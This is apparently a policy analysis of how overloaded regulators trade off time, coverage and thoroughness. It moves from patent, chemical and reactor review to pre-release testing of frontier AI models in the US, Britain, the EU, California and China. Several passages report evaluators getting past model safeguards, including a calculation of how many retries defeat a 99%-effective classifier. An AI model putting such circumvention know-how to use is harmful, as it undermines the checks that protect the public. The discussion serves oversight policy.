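| April 6, 2026 | 776,995 |

The wait kept lengthening after the backlog began to shrink, reaching 22.2 months in February 2026, according to USPTO (2026) testimony to Congress. This can happen because the figure measures how long newly examined applications have waited, and many of them were filed while the backlog was still growing. An agency that adds capacity may therefore seem to slow down for a year or more.

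The patent office aimed to reduce its backlog to about 688,000 applications by the end of September 2026. In April it still had to cut the backlog by about 89,000, more than it had managed in the previous 15 months. It was struggling even though new filings had grown by only 2% in fiscal 2025, to about 475,000, far slower than the yearly doubling in some examples of overloaded evaluators.

The patent office examines every application, so coverage did not fall, but the time allowed limits how thoroughly examiners can review each one. They spend an average of 19 hours on an application, spread over several years. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

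Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the patent office's promotion system to study the effect of review time. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allotted time by about 10% to 15%. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at a junior grade and 23.4 at a senior one. An examiner of compound tools, a much simpler field, gets 19.7 hours at the junior grade and 10.2 at the senior one.

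Frakes and Wasserman tracked about 9,000 patent examiners' decisions on more than a million applications between 2002 and 2012. As examiners rose in grade and their time per application fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, with the lower figure accounting for years of experience. The study compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier grade, so lasting differences in leniency between examiners could not explain the rise. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious, a rejection that takes more work than most others.

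Promotion can change more than an examiner's time, since the two most senior steps also let examiners sign decisions without a supervisor. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that did not change supervision. The European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, were less likely to accept the inventions that American examiners had approved after a promotion. This suggests that many of the extra grants were mistakes rather than correct approvals of inventions that inexperienced examiners would have wrongly rejected.

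*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) also looked at drug patents. Companies usually patent a drug's active ingredient first and later seek "secondary" patents on features such as how patients take it. After examiners were promoted, the share of their approved secondary patents that the European office also accepted fell by about 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to define and search for, showed no such fall.

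The decline was also larger when the American examiner could not have seen a European search report, so sharing another evaluator's work may make up for some lost time. In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the quality of secondary drug patents improved, which supports the view that lack of time caused the decline.

Giving examiners two extra hours for each of 475,000 applications a year would take about 950,000 hours. If an examiner spends 1,500 hours a year on applications, that would require more than 600 people. Giving extra time to only some applications would cost less. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's secondary drug patents would make generic drugs available earlier, by a total of 16.9 years across all the affected drugs. The savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra time.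 However, companies might develop fewer new drugs if they expected to lose their monopolies sooner, so the overall benefit is uncertain.

The Patent Office's funding can also affect its decisions. The office collects some fees only after it grants a patent, and an applicant can keep restarting the examination after a rejection. Frakes and Wasserman argue that an office short of money therefore has a reason to grant too many patents. They propose changing the fees and limiting repeat applications, as well as giving examiners more time.

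### Chemicals and the default when time runs out

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. They had to submit the safety data they already had but generally did not have to run new tests. If the EPA took no action within 90 days, the company could start production. A shortage of staff could therefore let a chemical onto the market after little or no serious examination, without creating a visible backlog.

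Congress reversed this default in 2016. The EPA must now rule on the risk of each new chemical before a company may make it. The agency still has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more, but the chemical stays off the market if the agency is late. The EPA has often missed the deadline. A staff shortage now makes companies and customers wait longer for safe chemicals, whereas before the reform it could expose people to unexamined ones.

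The EPA must also refund the applicant's fee if its decision is late. This gives the agency a reason to hurry, but it takes away money when the agency is already behind. The FDA's fees create the same problem. If a regulator misses its targets because it has too few reviewers, losing the money that pays them will delay the next year's reviews further.

Reassessing old products can take up reviewers needed for new ones. Carpenter and colleagues recount that in 1988 Congress told the EPA to reassess 700 pesticide substances within ten years, an average of 70 a year. Later laws added deadlines and gave the agency income from fees. An agency that has let products through with little examination may therefore have to review them again if the legislature later requires a proper assessment.

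### Nuclear reviews and the attempt to shorten them

A reactor cannot operate until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses it, so an overloaded NRC delays new reactors. Applicants bear most of the cost because they pay for the review by the hour.

The NRC can bill applicants for additional hours of review, whereas the FDA risks losing money if it takes too long. Hourly billing protects thoroughness, because the NRC can ask another question without exhausting its budget. But it also gives the agency less reason to consider whether the answer is worth the cost, and some applicants may run out of money before the review ends.

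Recent reforms are meant to speed up reactor licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered fees for advanced reactor applicants and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) more freedom in hiring and pay. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

Dave and colleagues estimate that a conventional reactor review takes 42 months. To do the same work in 18 months, the NRC would need about 2.3 times as many people on each review, if they could work in parallel. The agency's slow hiring would make that difficult. The NRC could also meet the deadline by reusing earlier reviews, dropping unnecessary questions or examining reactors less carefully. An on-time decision would not show which of these methods the NRC had used, so review time is a poor measure of whether the reform worked.

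### Products that reviewers have not seen before

A regulator that knows little about a new kind of product needs longer to reach the same confidence. The regulator in the earlier example needed three months to reduce its uncertainty from 4 to 2. If it had started at 16, it would have needed more than five. The first gene therapies, which treat disease by altering a patient's genes, posed this problem because reviewers had few earlier products to compare them with.

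The FDA tends to have less time to review novel drugs. Priority drugs are often the most innovative, and the agency has only six months to review them. The short deadline makes sense because their patients may have no other treatment. Carpenter and colleagues also found little difference between priority and standard drugs in the link between deadlines and safety problems. Still, the FDA needs its experts ready before a priority application arrives.

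The Patent Office gives examiners more time for applications in complicated fields, but it sets the amount when a technology first appears and rarely updates it. Frakes and Wasserman report that most allotments had barely changed since 1976, apart from the two hours added in 2010. If inventions in a field become more complicated, examiners fall behind even when the number of applications stays the same.

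### What a fixed product cannot show

In all these agencies, the rule for unfinished work did much to determine which error a shortage would cause.

| Regime | What happens if reviewers run out of time | What tends to give way |
|---|---|---|
| FDA before 1992 | The drug stays off the market | Time |
| FDA since 1992 | The drug stays off the market, but the agency risks its fees | Budget, and possibly the care taken just before deadlines |
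| Patent Office | The application waits for an examiner, who must then grant it unless there is a reason to reject it | Time and thoroughness |
| EPA under the 1976 law | The company may make the chemical | Coverage and thoroughness |
| EPA since 2016 | The chemical stays off the market, and the agency refunds the fee | Time |
| NRC | The reactor cannot operate, and the applicant keeps paying | Time and the applicant's money |

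These agencies review products that mostly stay the same. A drug's molecule does not change during a ten-month review, and the approved drug may stay in use for decades. A product that changed every three months would go through about three new versions during a review of that length. Reviewers could reuse some of what they had learned from earlier versions, but the history of drug and patent review gives little indication of how much.

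Extending Carpenter's formula shows why this matters. Suppose that a product's danger changes unpredictably during the review, adding 1 to the regulator's uncertainty each year. With the same quality of evidence as before, the uncertainty can no longer fall below 1, however long the review lasts. If the changes add 4 a year, the minimum rises to 2, and a longer deadline would not lower it. To bring it back to 1, reviewers would have to learn four times as fast, which might require four times as many of them.

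The studies of hurried reviews also needed more time than a fast-changing product would allow. Carpenter and colleagues needed years of warnings and withdrawals to look for an effect of deadlines, and researchers still disagree about what they found. If each version of a product lasted only a few months, users might move on to the next before anyone could tell whether the review had been too short.

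## How AI models are tested before release, and with what resources

Companies replace frontier models within months, so governments have had little time to build a review process like those for drugs or reactors. Most governments cannot stop a release. American and British evaluators test what developers agree to share, while California relies on developers' own reports. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model, but the company does not need its approval before release. China requires clearance before a company offers a model to the public, though its reviewers look mainly for forbidden content.

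| Regime | Legal basis | Who tests | Staff and budget | Models tested | Time allowed before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements since 2024; Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 | CAISI, a Commerce Department unit; the National Security Agency (NSA) leads on classified hacking tests | CAISI: $10 million a year, no official headcount on its website; NSA's share not public | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None under the order, but the government used export controls in June 2026 |
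| Britain | None; developers volunteer | AI Security Institute (AISI) | About £66 million a year; more than three times CAISI's staff | More than 30 by December 2025 | Whatever the developer agrees to | None |
| European Union | AI Act of 2024 | Developers; the AI Office may run its own tests | More than 125 staff for all the office's duties | Not public | No fixed period | Can restrict or withdraw a model, since August 2026 |
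| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers | No state testing staff | None by the state | No fixed period | None; the state can fine developers |
| China | Interim Measures of 2023 | The company or an assessor it hires; officials then review | Not public | 346 services cleared by March 2025 | The measures set no deadline | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public |

### The American testing centre

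The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Since fall 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

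No law requires developers to work with CAISI, so it depends on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. The announcement doesn't name the models or say how many of the evaluations took place before release, so outsiders can't work out CAISI's coverage.

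According to its official page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is responsible not only for testing but also for writing security guidelines, comparing American models with foreign ones, looking for backdoors in foreign models and representing the United States abroad.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). IFP, a think tank, also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. Over the three years, CAISI received at most $40 million. Even if all of that money went to evaluations, they cost no more than about $1 million each on average. The cheapest private audits cost about the same.

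CAISI's yearly appropriation stayed flat while frontier models became much harder to test. IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for staff to develop tests and standards, and $13.7 million for staff to run the tests and monitor the field. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would employ about 43 people, with nothing left for other expenses.

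IFP assumes that a test, once built, can run for many years before it needs a major update, which would free the people who built it for other work. Frontier models have made tests obsolete much faster than that. If CAISI had to keep replacing its tests, even $84 million might be too little.

The president's budget for fiscal 2027 requests $27 million, but officials prepared it before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A House bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know the right figure. The money also has to pay for staff who could earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit them for limited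 periods.

### The order on voluntary sharing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary three-step review.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
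2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure and need to fix their software.

The 30-day period is a maximum and ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before its public release. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes compulsory licensing or approval. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, although CAISI had two years of experience with such tests.

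The definition of a covered model depends only on hacking ability, so the review would not cover a model that hacked poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that there could also be gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the dangers. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for the tests.

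The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't take money from AI developers, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the government could use them sooner than it could build a new agency. However, another check would lengthen the review. The paper also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

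### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic concluded it had to switch both models off for everyone.

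The government imposed the ban because of a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in other publicly available models. According to Techopedia, Anthropic argued that researchers could reproduce the same behaviour with GPT-5.5, its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban removed little of the danger, because attackers could use another model.

On June 30, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Techopedia reports that CAISI found the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of attempts. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

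CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results had little influence, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. The article describes the ban as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A larger testing staff would probably not have changed the decision, since nobody had to consult the staff CAISI already had.

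OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

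On June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said publicly that it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default". According to Techopedia, Lutnick had reportedly phoned Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. Anthropic's two best models were still switched off, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

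The White House then withdrew its request, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI had scheduled the general release for July 9. The public waited 13 days longer than the first 20 companies, which is short compared with the ten months allowed for an ordinary drug. The government has not published any findings from those 13 days that would show whether the wait made the release safer.

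In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) worry that improvised restrictions could discourage companies from reporting dangers. No law then required a developer that found a dangerous biological ability in its next model to tell the federal government. If telling officials could lead to a sudden ban, executives might keep quiet, and the government would lose time to prepare. They also think hacking was a comparatively easy case, because defenders can fix software within weeks, while vaccines and protective equipment take much longer. They judge that neither the government nor private evaluators were ready to test models at scale before release.

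### A framework that outsiders can't read

A White House official said the voluntary review that the June order called for was ready by its August 1 deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document.

On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit against the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had dealt with OpenAI. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wants to see the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part. By Allen's account, the framework covers only closed models, which leaves out open ones, the hardest to withdraw.

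The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but no good reason to withhold the names of the companies, the length of each review or what happens when a model does badly. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell how many models the government has reviewed or whether it uses the full 30 days.

### Leadership, publications and the September accord

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

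In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd objected that published results help other researchers and warn companies about insecure Chinese models. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI continue its own work alongside it. The halt seems to have been incomplete, because CAISI's page links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

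When evaluators don't publish their results, other testers may waste capacity repeating the same work. Those testers also lose the kind of help that American patent examiners got from European search reports. Some findings, such as working methods of attack, would be dangerous to publish in full, but CAISI could share them privately with other evaluators.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. On November 8, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass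 the industry. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money and influence, which it lacked in June.

The Trump administration has turned to private auditors. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

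That gave the companies four weeks to hire auditors, who were already scarce, though the audits don't have to be finished by that deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

According to Transformer, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, and would authorize $100 million for CAISI. Developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

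### Britain's larger institute

The British government's AISI has no more legal power than CAISI, but it has a budget of about £66 million a year. According to Transformer, that is almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan, and AISI has more than three times as many staff.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers more than 30 models tested over two years. CAISI counts evaluations rather than models, so the totals don't show which institute has done more. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, but doing so became harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a method that worked across many harmful biological requests rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Better safeguards protect the public, but in this case evaluators needed over 40 times as long to reach the same kind of finding.

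AISI also publishes more than CAISI and appears more often in developers' safety documents. Transformer notes that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found vulnerabilities that the documents don't list, since some of its testing is classified and the administration had restricted what it could publish.

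The institute's influence may come as much from its connections as from its budget. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its staff work closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. In Washington, CAISI's experts had no comparable access to the people who decided what to do about Fable 5.

IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because both countries are testing roughly the same models and a government ten times as large doesn't have to spend ten times as much on the same test. The two countries' institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, which could save each some work if both can disclose their findings.

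### Duties without prior approval in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes developers mainly responsible for testing. It applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

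These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models, either itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

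A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. If the AI Office has too few people to examine a new model promptly, the model reaches the public anyway, much as chemicals did under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Commission can act later, but that may be too late if the model's weights have been published.

The European Commission says its AI Office has more than 125 staff. That number includes lawyers and policy specialists with many other duties under the EU's AI Act, so it doesn't show how many could test a frontier model. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with safety evaluation. It has not published how many models the office itself has tested.

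Many leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Under the code, they should generally use independent evaluators as well as their own staff. One exception applies when a developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator available. This prevents a model from being delayed when evaluators are busy, but it also means a shortage of evaluators reduces outside testing when demand for it is highest.

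### California's reporting law after one year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires companies to disclose how they manage risk but leaves the testing to them. Large developers must publish a safety framework. Before deploying a new frontier model, any frontier developer must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

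Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Review before public release can miss catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must also send the office summaries of these risks, normally every three months (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*).

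The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, but it has no dedicated staff to find violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which is more sympathetic to the law, warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless the emergency office analyses them.

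If five large developers each filed four summaries a year, the office would receive only 20. But only someone who understands frontier models could judge whether a summary leaves out something important, and those people are in demand elsewhere.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a group led by Scott Singer, reviews the law a year after it passed. It defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

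Singer and colleagues still conclude that California must improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. In this they partly concede ARI's objection, since companies began reporting before the state could check them. The emergency office's first annual summary of incidents is due by law in 2027, so there is no official public count yet.

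### Clearance before release in China

China comes closest to approval regulation. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, a company submits its assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and waits for clearance before launching a chatbot.

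The company can test the model itself or hire an assessor. Technical guidance from 2024 describes how.

1. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, among them political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It checks separately that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

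Fixed quotas like these are quick to apply and let one regulator handle many services. The Cyberspace Administration had cleared 346 by March 31, 2025. It does not publish the number of reviewers or the cost. The measures set no time limit, so a shortage of staff would delay companies rather than let unexamined services through.

China's tests provide little information about the dangers that most concern American and British evaluators. A model could give acceptable answers to 1,000 questions about politics and privacy and still be able to break into a computer network. The measures also exempt models that a company uses internally or offers only abroad. China has the strongest power to stop a release, but uses it mostly to control what chatbots tell the public.

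Chinese researchers have begun to call for a broader approach. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set thresholds in advance and remain able to shut a system down or return to an earlier version.

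Qiao and colleagues also assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. Most had done better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying what companies told them. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used only public information up to the end of August 2026, so it may underrate countries that test models in secret.

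## How far the models' assumptions fit the real regimes

In most of the formal models, a company finishes a product, and a regulator tests it and decides whether to allow its release. Few governments regulate frontier AI this way. Some of the models are still useful when their assumptions fail, but the main results of others no longer hold.

### Whether frontier AI is enough like a drug

Daniel Carpenter, whose models describe drug review, argues with Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. A drug regulator knows what the product is, who makes it and whether the company has run the required tests. It also knows which injuries to look for and can estimate how likely they are. Companies would struggle to develop and sell a drug in secret, because doctors, hospitals and insurers would notice.

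Frontier AI differs in that users who have a model's weights can modify it, developers share little about how they test, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules and measuring catastrophic risk.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval regulation is impossible. The American drug law of 1906 only let officials inspect and remove drugs already on sale, and review before sale came three decades later. AI regulators could also start with weaker powers and learn. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach could fail if the worst harm came first and could not be undone.

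*Certified Safe* cites their paper and is more optimistic, though it doesn't answer them point by point. It observes that frontier developers all follow roughly the same steps: they design a model, train it for months at great expense, test it, release it and monitor it. A regulator could place checkpoints between these steps, as the FAA does for new aircraft. It would authorize training in advance, agree on safety requirements and tests during training, and certify the model only if it passed. A threshold for training computation would exempt most models.

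That threshold may not work for long. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters could beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a standard test. If smaller models can catch up that quickly, a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous ones, but lowering it would bring in many more applicants. *Certified Safe* also accepts that regulators don't yet know how to list every safety requirement or prove by experiment that a model meets them, so the two papers largely agree on the hardest problem.

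### The power to refuse

American law doesn't give any agency a general power to refuse the release of an AI model, but the government blocked Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The president's order had ruled out compulsory licensing only ten days earlier, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the administration's actions a de facto licensing regime.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) uses the same episode to argue for compulsory vetting. Another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government treated it differently. Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto, and that Congress should replace it with a predictable, evidence-based process.

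Under this proposal, every frontier developer would have to submit its models for independent evaluation and could not release a model that failed. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and evaluation would continue after release. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. CAISI could use classified information more easily. Private auditors might be better protected from political pressure, but they would depend on developers' fees. Sexton wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, whichever does the vetting.

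Sexton also wants a time limit on any decision to block a model. This would protect developers from bans based on outdated evidence, but if a block expired before busy evaluators could re-evaluate the model, it would be released anyway.

Congress has considered several narrower powers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require private auditors to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let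 Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to recall a product also controls its release in practice. This is plausible for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, if the regulator finds the danger quickly. It isn't true of a model whose weights the developer has published.

A regulator with no power to refuse or recall a technology can't enforce Carpenter's approval threshold or Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, so neither has a direct use. The detection model can still show what evaluators are likely to miss, but the evaluators' findings would affect a release only through publicity, liability or the developer's own caution.

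### Few developers, but more work for each model

Many examples of overloaded regulators involve too many applications. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, estimates that frontier AI has only about five leading developers. The number of AI models is therefore a smaller problem than the work needed to evaluate each one.

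The published figures allow only a rough estimate of staff time per evaluation. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements with developers, or about 23 a year. Its funding could pay for roughly 43 technical staff, so each evaluation would get at most about 1.9 person-years of work. Britain's AISI tested about 15 models a year with more than three times as many staff, which suggests roughly nine person-years per model. Both institutes also do other work, and an evaluation isn't the same unit as a model, so the true figures could be much lower.

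If five developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs two person-years of testing, the testing takes 40 person-years annually, which 43 people could just about handle.

| Change | Models per year | Person-years per model | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| A sixth developer reaches the frontier | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| Each model needs as much work as AISI's figures suggest | 20 | 9 | 180 |

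Evaluators also have to build new tests, and much of this work doesn't depend on the number of releases. If *D* is the yearly work of building tests, the capacity inequality becomes

*V* × *L* + *D* ≤ *C*.

Timing people on one set of three-week tasks can take more than five person-years, which is over twice the estimate above for the staff time of an average CAISI evaluation. Evaluators can reuse the tasks for several models until the tasks become too easy. Faster progress therefore raises *D* even if developers release no more models than before.

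The number of models could still become a problem if regulators count every update. Khan notes that assessments could multiply as versions and internal uses do. If each of the 20 models had five updates a year, and each update needed a fifth of a full evaluation, the testing load would double.

Khan also questions whether so few developers need a new industry of private auditors. Governments usually license outside assessors when they have too many products to assess themselves. With about five developers, a government team might be faster to set up and more independent. The main expense would be experts and secure computing facilities, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. Governments are already willing to employ many people to supervise banks closely. American agencies had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

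Xie's interaction model matters less for frontier AI than for drugs because there are so few applicants. If 20 AI models arrive each year and each stays in use for a year, evaluators would have about 400 pairs to check, compared with tens of thousands in the drug example. The number of pairs would still grow with the square of the number of models arriving each year.

### What happens when the clock runs out

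In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposed federal framework that Khan reviews clause by clause. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

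Khan points out that this rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Suppose an evaluator has two teams, each of which needs 30 days per model. They can evaluate 24 models a year, which seems enough for 20 releases. But competing developers may launch at about the same time. If five models arrive together every three months and the evaluator has 30 days to finish, it can evaluate only two of the five in time.

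| Rule if the evaluator is late | Fully evaluated before release, per year | Released without a full evaluation, per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may release the model | 8 | 12 | 30 days |
| The evaluator gets 30 more days, then the developer may release it | 16 | 4 | 48 days |
| The developer must wait for the evaluation | 20 | 0 | 54 days |

Evaluators can thus have enough capacity for the year and still leave most models without a full evaluation. In this example, making developers wait would add 24 days on average and ensure that evaluators examined every model. If each evaluation took 60 days, neither team could finish one by the original deadline, and under the strictest rule the backlog would grow by eight models a year.

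American chemical regulation has used both defaults: automatic permission before 2016 and a compulsory wait since then.

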